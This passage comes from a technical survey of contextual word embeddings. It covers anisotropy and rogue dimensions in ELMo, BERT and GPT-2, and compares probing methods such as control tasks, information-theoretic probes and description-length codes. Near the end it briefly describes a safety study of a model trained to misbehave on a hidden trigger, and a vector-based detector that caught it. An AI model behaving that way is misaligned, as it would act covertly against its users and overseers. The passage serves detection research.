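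The excess of intra-sentence similarity over the baseline also changes with anisotropy. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that the average cosine similarity between random words in BERT was 0.15 in layer 1 and 0.51 in layer 11. If the words of a ten-word sentence were only as similar to each other as random words are, their adjusted intra-sentence similarity would still be 0.33 at layer 1 and 0.24 at layer 11. BERT's scores above the baseline, and part of their decline in higher layers, could therefore arise even if sharing a sentence had no effect. A fairer baseline would be the intra-sentence similarity of artificial sentences made of random words.

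### Does a static vector explain less than 5% of the variance?

After subtracting the baseline, Ethayarajh reports an average MEV below 5% in every layer of all three networks, and concludes that even the best static embedding would be a poor replacement for contextual vectors. Without the subtraction, the average is still below 5% in every layer of ELMo and BERT, but about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

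These numbers can't come from the formula as stated. Take $n$ vectors of length 1 with average pairwise cosine $c$. By the calculation above, their mean $\bar x$ has squared length $c+(1-c)/n$. The projections of the vectors onto the direction of $\bar x$ average $\lVert\bar x\rVert$, so the average of their squares is at least $\lVert\bar x\rVert^2$. The average squared length of the vectors is 1, and the best single direction does at least as well as the direction of the mean. Therefore

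$$\mathrm{MEV}\ge c+\frac{1-c}{n}\ge c$$

A word's MEV is at least its unadjusted self-similarity, so it must be 100% in ELMo's layer 0, where self-similarity is 1. Ethayarajh also writes, in a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, that a static embedding should explain 100% of the variance if there is no contextualisation. Yet the reported figure for this layer is below 5%, and subtracting the baseline can't account for the difference because the unadjusted figure is also below 5%. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 and occurrences of the same word are more similar than that, so MEV should be above 60%, not 30%.

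If vectors differ in length, the derivation still holds with a weighted average of the cosines, in which longer vectors count for more. Unequal lengths could therefore explain the gap only if the long vectors were less alike than the short ones, which would bring MEV below the ordinary average cosine. In ELMo's layer 0, all vectors of a word are identical, so their lengths don't differ. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between words in first position and 0.62 between words elsewhere. The first-position vectors also have extreme values in some dimensions, so they are probably long, and giving them more weight would raise MEV.

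A more likely explanation is that the calculation measured variance around the word's own mean. Most software for principal components subtracts the mean first, which removes the part that a static vector can represent. Suppose a word has four vectors: (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). Their average cosine is 0.87. The single vector (3, 0, 0) is close to all of them, and the stated formula gives an MEV of 90%. Subtracting the mean leaves only the small differences between the vectors, and the best direction explains 50% of the remaining variance.

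Even this second calculation probably wouldn't give averages below 5%. A word with $n$ vectors varies around its mean in at most $n-1$ independent directions, so the direction that explains the most variation must explain at least $1/(n-1)$ of it, or 25% for a word with five contexts. For the average to fall below 5%, most of the sampled words would need more than 20 contexts.

Mixing the two calculations could produce lower values. TruncatedSVD, from the widely used scikit-learn library, finds the best direction without subtracting the mean but reports the share of variance around the mean. In the four-vector example, it would find the direction of (3, 0, 0), along which the vectors don't vary, and report 0%. For GPT-2, words that sometimes begin a sentence would have a few extreme vectors, and so a lot of variance in the direction it finds. This could be why the reported MEV is high in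 layers 2 to 11, the layers where first-position vectors are nearly identical.

The 5% figure doesn't show that static vectors are poor replacements, whichever routine produced it. A low score of this kind means that a word's vectors vary in many directions around their mean, but it doesn't measure how far they lie from that mean. The formula as stated would instead overstate how well static vectors can replace contextual ones. In GPT-2, much of what a single direction explains is common to all words, so that shared part wouldn't help to tell "dog" from "mouse".

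Ethayarajh found that static vectors keep useful information. The static vector for each word was the first principal component of its contextual vectors at one layer. Ethayarajh tested these vectors on nine benchmarks, which covered word similarity, analogies and sorting words into categories. The table shows results for two of the benchmarks, and the number of the nine on which each set of vectors did better than GloVe.

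| Static vectors | Word similarity (SimLex999) | Analogies (MSR) | Better than GloVe (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.312 | |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.276 | 0.326 | 5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 0.215 | 0.268 | 5 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.389 | 7 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.307 | 3 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.174 | 0.081 | 1 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.140 | 0.021 | 1 |

Static vectors from BERT's first layer did best overall. Ethayarajh writes that the other layers of BERT and ELMo also beat GloVe on most benchmarks, but BERT's top two layers beat it on only three of nine. Lower layers generally gave better static vectors, as one would expect if their representations change less with context.

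These results also suggest that the components were calculated without subtracting the mean from the vectors. With the mean subtracted, a component would be a direction of variation around the word's mean vector, which has an arbitrary sign and no particular connection to the word's meaning. Such directions would be unlikely to perform better than GloVe on analogies, but the direction of the mean vector could.

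### A few dominant dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether anisotropy belongs to the whole vector or only to some of its dimensions. The cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is a sum with one term per dimension,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

so they could average each term over 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia and see which dimensions contribute most. They tested GPT-2, BERT and two other Transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions.

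In every network, one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosines between pairs of word vectors. The last column of the next table shows how much of the variation in these cosines can still be predicted after the three largest dimensions are removed.

| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from largest dimension | Share from largest three | Predictable without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.63 | 32% | 64% | 89% |
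| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.49 | 35% | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 61% | 85% |
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 80% | 34% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 70% | 21% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 95% |

In XLNet's final layer, a single dimension averages 180, while the other 767 average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, but the squares of the other values typically add up to only about 460. This one dimension therefore makes any two vectors point in nearly the same direction, even if their other values differ.

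These rogue dimensions affect the networks' predictions much less than they affect cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing a dimension that dominated the cosines hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The values of the rogue dimensions often depended on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input.

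They then repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five largest dimensions. The average cosine of random words was at most 0.25 in every layer. Self-similarity stayed high in all layers of all four networks, so the upper layers had kept much more information about the word than the original scores suggested. Intra-sentence similarity rose steadily from the lower layers to the upper ones in every network, much as Ethayarajh had found in ELMo. The contrast between ELMo and the two Transformers thus seems to come largely from a few dimensions. The experiment did not include ELMo, so it does not show whether ELMo's decline in self-similarity also depends on such dimensions.

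A simple correction is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Agreement improved in nearly every layer, and the upper layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones. They conclude that the upper layers still represent word meaning well, and that the rogue dimensions had hidden this.

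That conclusion doesn't invalidate the probing results, in which upper layers usually transferred worse, because a linear probe can give an unhelpful dimension a weight of zero. It does matter for the pronoun test that Peters and colleagues used to compare architectures, because that test relied on cosines, which include every dimension. Subtracting the phrase's average vector, as they did, also cancels any component that all words share, which may partly explain why it raised their scores.

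### Clusters and other measures

Vectors can have an average cosine of about 0 and still use only one dimension, as when half point east and half point west. *IsoScore* (2021) proposes a stricter measure, based on how evenly the vectors' variance is spread over all dimensions. GPT, GPT-2, BERT and a smaller version of BERT all scored below 0.18, where 1 would be perfectly even, and their scores did not decrease significantly from earlier to later layers. Ethayarajh's finding that anisotropy grows in higher layers therefore depends on measuring it by the average cosine.

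Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) used the centred version of the MEV ratio in *The Shape of Learning* and found another profile. They pooled the vectors of all words in a layer, subtracted their mean and calculated the share of variance along the direction in which the vectors vary most. In networks that predict text from left to right, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, this share was highest in the middle layers. In BERT and similar networks, it was more even across layers. GPT-2's top layer can therefore have the highest average cosine even though variation around the mean is most concentrated along one direction in the middle layers.

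Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces among the vectors of several networks. They argue that the vectors are isotropic within these structures but not across the whole space. On this view, a high average cosine reflects where the clusters lie relative to the origin, and vectors inside a cluster can still differ in many directions. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, found that the dominant directions differ between clusters. Removing each cluster's own dominant directions made the space more isotropic than removing the same directions from every vector, even when they removed fewer directions per cluster.

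A linear probe also relies on clusters. If nouns lie in one region and verbs in another, a flat boundary can separate them, but then the vectors aren't spread evenly. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus et al., 2024) shows that strict isotropy rules out clusters and therefore conflicts with linear classification. Some anisotropy is thus a normal result of encoding word classes in a form that a linear probe can detect. This also helps explain why studies disagree on whether making vectors more isotropic improves them.

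### Is anisotropy inherent to Transformers?

One explanation of anisotropy is that rare words' vectors drift in a common direction during training. At each step, the softmax moves the vectors of all words except the correct one that way, and rare words are hardly ever correct. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on networks that shouldn't be anisotropic if rare words are the cause. Transformers that read and predict characters or bytes have no rare words in their vocabulary, but in some layers they were at least as anisotropic as other Transformers. Every layer of the speech Transformers had an average cosine of 0.2 or more. Most image Transformers were anisotropic too, while most convolutional image networks were not.

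Godey and colleagues suspect that self-attention causes anisotropy instead. They took an untrained Transformer layer and added the same vector to all its inputs. The outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs, and adding a longer vector made the attention weights more concentrated on a few words. They then followed a BERT model through training. In most attention heads, the average query and the average key moved towards the same or opposite directions, and attention became more concentrated as this happened. Anisotropy could therefore be a side effect of learning to attend to specific words.

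The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation, and it doesn't prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Self-attention alone also can't explain anisotropy, because ELMo has no self-attention and its two LSTM layers are still anisotropic. Rare words could still be a cause in ELMo, because although it reads characters, it predicts whole words with a softmax.

Trained Transformers don't have to be anisotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic vectors. They trace this to how the models adjust their final normalisation step during training. The result doesn't settle what happens in the lower layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the internal layers of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and found that anisotropy grew during training before levelling off, though they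 used the centred measure.

Some work from 2025 and 2026 treats anisotropy as a defect to repair. *Shrink the longest* (2025) uses a method from topology to reduce it in pretrained models. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes Transformers in which the cosines between word vectors concentrate near 1, and spreads the vectors out by adding a term to the training objective. However, Razzhigaev and colleagues report that an earlier evaluation of several correction methods found no statistically significant improvement on other tasks.

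*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out that a single score, such as a later version of IsoScore, measures the amount of anisotropy but doesn't identify the directions responsible for it. This matters when comparing layers because a punctuation signal in one dimension and a cluster of verbs can both lower the score. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six current large language models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic one. Its analysis subtracts the average vector before calculating cosines.

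## Does a high probe score reflect the representation or the probe?

Most of the evidence about ELMo's layers comes from probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Part of a probe's score may therefore reflect what the probe memorised rather than what the encoder learned. Two ways to estimate the size of that part are to probe untrained networks and to train probes on random labels. The results cast doubt on the small difference between ELMo's layers in part-of-speech tagging, but much less on the larger differences in syntax.

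### Untrained networks that tag well

Zhang and Bowman mainly wanted to compare training objectives, and they included an untrained two-layer bidirectional LSTM as a baseline. They drew all its weights at random, including the word vectors at layer 0, and trained only the probe. They repeated the tests with 10% and 1% of the probe's training data. The smallest set had about 400 sentences.

| Task and share of the probe's data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM, layer 1 | Best language model |
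|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| CCG supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| CCG supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| CCG supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the probe's training data, the untrained network scored within about 3 points of the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags. With 1% of that data, it scored below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, though by only 0.3 points on supertags. The same cut in data lowered the language model's score on parts of speech by just 2 points.

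Zhang and Bowman explain the result as memorisation by the probe. An untrained LSTM still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, in a scrambled but consistent way. Given some 40,000 labelled sentences, a probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn to recognise the neighbours and memorise which tag goes with each combination of words. For example, it might learn that "play" after "the" is a noun, even if nothing in the vectors marks nouns as a class. With only 400 sentences, there are too few combinations for this to work.

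The scores for layer 0 show that the probe can at least memorise single words. In the untrained network, each word's layer-0 vector is a random list of numbers with no information about grammar. The probe still tagged 90.2% of words correctly, about the same as the most-frequent-tag rule.

To test the hypothesis for neighbouring words, Zhang and Bowman trained a probe to predict, from one word's vector, the word a fixed number of positions away. The targets were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained networks did better at this than every trained one, so the trained networks' lead in tagging must come from something other than memorised neighbours, presumably syntax. This result also weakens one objection by Kunz and Kuhlmann, that a random encoder may be an unfair baseline because it retains less information about neighbouring words. But the test explains only the lead of 3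 and 8 points. A probe on a trained network can memorise too, and the test doesn't show how much of the rest of the score comes from memorising.

Probes also predicted parts of speech more accurately from the first layer of the untrained networks than from the second, by 93.7% to 90.5% in one network, so a lower layer can have an advantage that doesn't come from training. In the bidirectional language models, the two layers were nearly level, and which was ahead depended on how much data the probe had. Layer 2 led by 0.2 to 0.4 points with all the data, and layer 1 led by 0.3 to 0.5 points with 1% of it. This was true for all four sizes of the models' training text.

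The shift from nearby to distant context also appears without training. In untrained networks with up to four layers, lower layers kept relatively more information about close neighbours and upper layers relatively more about distant ones.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation directly by giving the probe a task that it can learn in no other way. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging uses the same sentences and the same 45 tags, but assigns the tags at random:

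1. For each word type in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with the same probabilities as in the real data.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "play" draws "adverb", it is an adverb both on Broadway and in baseball.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, using the same vectors, and score it on new sentences.

The label of one word gives no clue to the label of any other, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and recall the tag. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

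$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, where the probe picks each word's head from all the words in the sentence. The control version randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, so that it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It scores each word $j$ as the head of word $i$ with $h_j^{\top}Ah_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

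The next table shows results for ELMo's layer 1. The MLPs have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless the table gives another number.

| Task and probe | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
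| Dependency edges, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependency edges, MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on parts of speech, but it learns random labels almost as well as real ones. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random labels right. For dependency edges, the MLP does slightly better on random rules than on real syntax.

Most of the MLP's capacity was unnecessary for tagging, since cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It made the bilinear probe much more selective but did not help the MLP on tagging, where selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity for tagging but greatly reduced accuracy on dependency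 edges.

A probe that can memorise may not do so when the real labels are easier to learn, so low selectivity is a reason for caution but doesn't measure how much the probe memorised. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs to look for real differences. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and then combined them. If so, the label reflects a distinction made by the probe rather than by ELMo.

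### Which of ELMo's layers is better at parts of speech?

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained layer 0. The table gives accuracy, with selectivity in brackets.

| Task and probe | Untrained LSTM | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.2 (26.0) | 96.6 (31.4) |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.1 (1.6) | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.0 (8.8) |
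| Dependency edges, bilinear | 79.9 (−4.3) | 89.7 (6.7) | 84.5 (6.2) |
| Dependency edges, MLP | 86.5 (−9.0) | 92.5 (−1.0) | 89.5 (1.4) |

The linear probe predicts parts of speech 0.6 points more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, much as in the original ELMo paper. It also predicts random labels 6.0 points more accurately from layer 1 (71.2% against 65.2%), so it is easier to tell from layer 1 which word a vector belongs to. Because the word itself is a strong clue to its part of speech, layer 1's small lead may come from preserving the word better, not from capturing more about nouns and verbs from context.

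The untrained LSTM, for example, tags parts of speech slightly better than ELMo's layer 2 when the probe is an MLP. But its vectors also make it much easier for the probe to memorise words. Layer 2 reaches nearly the same accuracy with less help from word identity, so it must supply other information that the untrained network lacks, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

Layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't show that it is the better layer for parts of speech. The difference comes entirely from its lower control accuracy, which can result simply because a layer retains less information about which word it represents. A hypothetical layer that scored 60% on real tags and 20% on random ones would have a selectivity of 40, higher than either of ELMo's layers, but would be very poor for tagging. Selectivity is good for choosing between probes on the same layer, where the vectors stay fixed.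 Between layers, information about parts of speech and about word identity can both change, and selectivity combines the two effects. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer is better.

Hewitt and colleagues later answered this question with conditional probing, which gives the probe layer 0 as well. This halved layer 1's lead for the 17 broad tags. They also tested the finer English tags, which are closer to those in the control-task experiment, and the lead fell from 0.04 bits to 0.01. So layer 1 holds at most slightly more part-of-speech information from context.

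The case for layer 1 is stronger for dependency edges than for tagging. Hewitt and Liang describe the greater selectivity of probes on layer 2 as "consistent across all probes", but the bilinear probe is an exception. It is 5.2 points more accurate on layer 1 and half a point more selective. The difference in selectivity is best treated as a tie, because the same probe on the same layer scores 89.0 in one of their tables and 89.7 in another. Even so, layer 1 is much more accurate here without being less selective, as it is in tagging. With the MLP, layer 1 is 3.0 points more accurate but 2.4 points less selective, so the result depends partly on the probe.

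The control task for edges is also harder to interpret. To attach a word to the end of the sentence, the probe has to identify the last word from its vector. Control accuracy therefore measures how well the vectors encode both position and word identity.

### Can an encoder add information at all?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of handicapping the probe. If the aim is to find out how much a vector $R$ reveals about a tag $T$, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information:

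$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a probe $q$ gives an estimate. Its average loss, $H_q(T\mid R)$, can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

A probe with a lower loss brings the bound closer to the true value, so they favour the best probe available, however complex. On this view, a probe can learn the task only if the representation contains the information, so "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe has learned the task" are not competing explanations.

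Their next step undermines the whole exercise. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a sentence $S$ can increase the information it carries about the tags, so $I(T;S)\ge I(T;R)$. Now suppose that the encoder never gives the same vector to words in two different sentences, which is very likely when vectors consist of hundreds of real numbers. One could then, in principle, work backwards from the vector to the sentence, so the vector has at least as much information as the sentence. The two amounts must be equal:

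$$I(T;S)=I(T;R)$$

The result holds for any encoder that meets this condition, trained or not. It would make ELMo's two contextual layers equal on every task, and researchers using a perfect probe would learn only about English, not about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues accept that an encoder can make information easier to extract, and recommend that researchers define and measure ease of extraction instead of arguing about the size of probes.

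They also criticise control tasks. Real words are ambiguous, but in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so a lookup table with no learned weights solves the task perfectly for every word it has seen. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people memorise a great many words when they learn a language.

As an alternative, they propose control functions, which change the vectors and leave the labels alone. A control function $c$ replaces each contextual vector with a static one for the same word, and the gain from context is

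$$\mathcal G=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R)$$

They estimated this for a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. Compared with fastText's static vectors, which are built partly from letter sequences, BERT had a positive gain on parts of speech in only five languages. On dependency labels it had a gain in all eleven, and the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the total uncertainty.

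That percentage makes the gain look smaller than it is. For English dependency labels, fastText's static vectors leave 1.00 of the original 4.48 bits of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains with fastText. For English parts of speech, it cuts the remaining uncertainty by about 40%, from 0.39 bits to 0.23.

Some gains were negative, which the theory rules out. In Turkish, BERT's vectors seemed to contain 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than the static vectors did. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set. So even with the strongest probes they could find, their numbers partly measured how easy the information was to extract. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrows the dispute about controls by showing that random labels and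 random changes to the vectors are equivalent ways to control a probe.

Hewitt and colleagues reply, much like Alain and Bengio with their photograph of a lion, that processing can make the same information easier to use, as when someone decrypts a document. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family $\mathcal V$ of probes, such as all linear ones:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\bigl[-\log f[r](y)\bigr]$$

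This is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach when it predicts the label $y$ from the vector $r$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, processing can increase usable information, and layers can differ in how much they contain. Because the layer tests use a linear probe, they measure how much of the label a linear function can recover.

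### Counting the bits

Usable information still ignores how hard it is to find the best probe in the family. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* includes that effort in the score. Imagine a sender who has all the vectors $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same probe $p$, the cost would be

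$$L_p=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

A label takes 1 bit to send if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and no bits if the probe gives it a probability of one. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the sender also has to transmit it. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary facts about words takes many bits to describe.

Voita and Titov calculate the cost in two ways. The variational code describes the probe's weights explicitly:

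$$L^{var}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)+\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\bigl[L_{p_\theta}\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over possible weights $\theta$ that sender and receiver agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length needed to send the probe, and it measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$. The second is the code length needed to send the labels once the receiver has the probe, which is $L_p$ from above, averaged over $\beta$.

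The online code never sends the probe. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any model, at $\log_2K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on them and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

$$L^{online}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

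Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe must encode 1,000 labels of four kinds, and that the first 100 take 2 bits each. On one layer, the probe has by then learned enough to give the right label a probability of 0.8, so the other 900 labels take 0.32 bits each and the total is 490 bits. On another layer, the probability is only 0.4 for the next 400 labels and reaches 0.8 for the last 500. The total is then 890 bits, although both probes end up equally good. The online code's single score thus reflects how well a probe does with less training data, which Zhang and Bowman tested by using smaller training sets.

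Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In each cell, the first number is for real part-of-speech tags and the second is for random labels.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
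| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This makes sense, because a random label depends only on the word, while a real one can also depend on the sentence. Yet the random labels take 60% to 75% more bits to encode, since the probe has to learn each word's label separately. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random labels in eight, but the real labels always took fewer bits.

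The variational code also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. For real tags at layer 1, it kept 55 of 1,000 units in one hidden layer and 35 of 1,000 in the other, compared with 272 and 260 for random labels. Hewitt and Liang had reached a similarly small probe by trial and error.

Of ELMo's two contextual layers, layer 2 needs about 20% more bits than layer 1 for the real tags with either code. This ranking by description length was the same for all five random seeds, while the ranking by accuracy was not. The stable ranking doesn't explain why layer 1 is better, however. Random labels also take fewer bits to transmit from layer 1, so its shorter code for real tags may again come from how easily the probe can identify the word. Description length penalises a probe for memorising, but it doesn't separate the word's contribution from the context's. Hewitt and colleagues point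 out that one could combine it with conditional probing, which would address this.

Voita and Titov conclude from their edge-probing experiments that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks. That is true of the variational code, but the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 for named entities (26 kilobits against 27) and relations (8.6 against 8.8), the two tasks on which layer 2 has the higher accuracy.

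The two codes also give different estimates of how much training contributes. The table compares layer 1 with the random encoder that keeps ELMo's layer 0. The last two columns, calculated from the published code lengths, show how much of the reduction in code length relative to layer 0 comes from training.

| Task | Layer 0, online (kilobits) | Random layer 1, online | Trained layer 1, online | Share from training, online | Share from training, variational |
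|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 38% | 23% |
| Dependencies | 175 | 106 | 74 | 32% | 29% |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 88% | 47% |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 91% | 43% |

For parts of speech and dependencies, both codes and the accuracies show that most of the benefit of context needs no training. For constituents and semantic roles, the share that comes from training is about twice as large when measured with the online code as with the variational one. Both codes estimate the same minimum, so at least one must be well above it in these cases. The two codes generally rank the layers the same way, but the sizes of the differences between layers don't match.

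### What researchers do now

Control tasks and selectivity have become standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* has a section on them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied them to 25 language models, from BERT to models with 8 billion parameters. Its probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, or base word ("walk" for "walked"). Linear probes were again more selective than MLPs. With accuracy measured from 0 to 1, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes at every depth.

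Li and Subramani take the low figure to mean that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy on lexemes. But the form of a word nearly always determines its lexeme, just as it determines the random label in a control task. A probe that can identify the word form can therefore predict both, and selectivity would be near zero even if the vectors encoded word identity perfectly. Control tasks work best for properties that vary with context or that many different words share.

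Other recent controls lack the overlap in words between training and test data that made the original test demanding. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual question-answering test a random answer from A to D. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which uses artificial tasks such as matching brackets, shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. In the second study, accuracy on the shuffled labels stayed at the baseline in every layer, as expected for a probe of any capacity, because labels memorised for one input don't help with a new one. Such controls can reveal leaks between training and test data, but they don't show whether the probe could have learned the real task by memorising.

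Description-length probes also appear in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which both cite Voita and Titov for the method.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) revives untrained networks as a formal test. It takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Similarly, a simple probe on a BERT with random weights could predict whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. The paper proposes treating randomised networks as a null hypothesis that a finding has to beat. For probing, this eliminated some false discoveries and made many other effects much smaller. The paper also suggests milder versions, such as randomising a single block or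 using a partly trained copy, to find out where an effect comes from.

Garg asks researchers to choose their baseline before they see the probe's score, and uses four well-known studies of language models to show why. In one, probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's internal vectors with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only short sequences of words or letters from the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. The probes may have detected something the model inferred about its users, but these scores can't establish that, because the text alone was enough to predict the same attributes about as accurately.

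Testing a probe on unfamiliar material is a stronger check. In another of the four studies, probes were trained to tell true statements from false ones about which of two numbers is larger, then tested on translations between Spanish and English. A classifier based on wording alone fell to chance (0.49) on the translations, while the probes scored 0.97. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar case from AI safety, in which researchers trained a model to misbehave when its input contained a trigger. They built a detector from the difference between the model's average vectors for pairs of yes-or-no exchanges that could be unrelated to the trigger. The detector ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Since it had never seen the triggers, it can't have memorised them.

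## Does the network use the information a probe can read?

A probe can show that a vector contains information, but the network may not use it. Suppose the last layer of a language model gives each word two values. The first is positive after a plural subject, and the network uses it to choose between "greet" and "greets". The second records whether the current word has a capital letter, but its output weights are all zero. A probe could read both values perfectly, but changing the second would not change any prediction.

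To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the vector and measure what happens to the predictions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) distinguishes three findings. If a probe succeeds, the information is present. If performance falls when researchers remove the information, the network was using it. If performance rises when they push the vector towards the correct label, the network had represented the information wrongly. Researchers have run the last two kinds of experiment on other LSTM language models and on BERT, but none of the experiments described here tested ELMo's own predictions this way.

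### Information a network doesn't need

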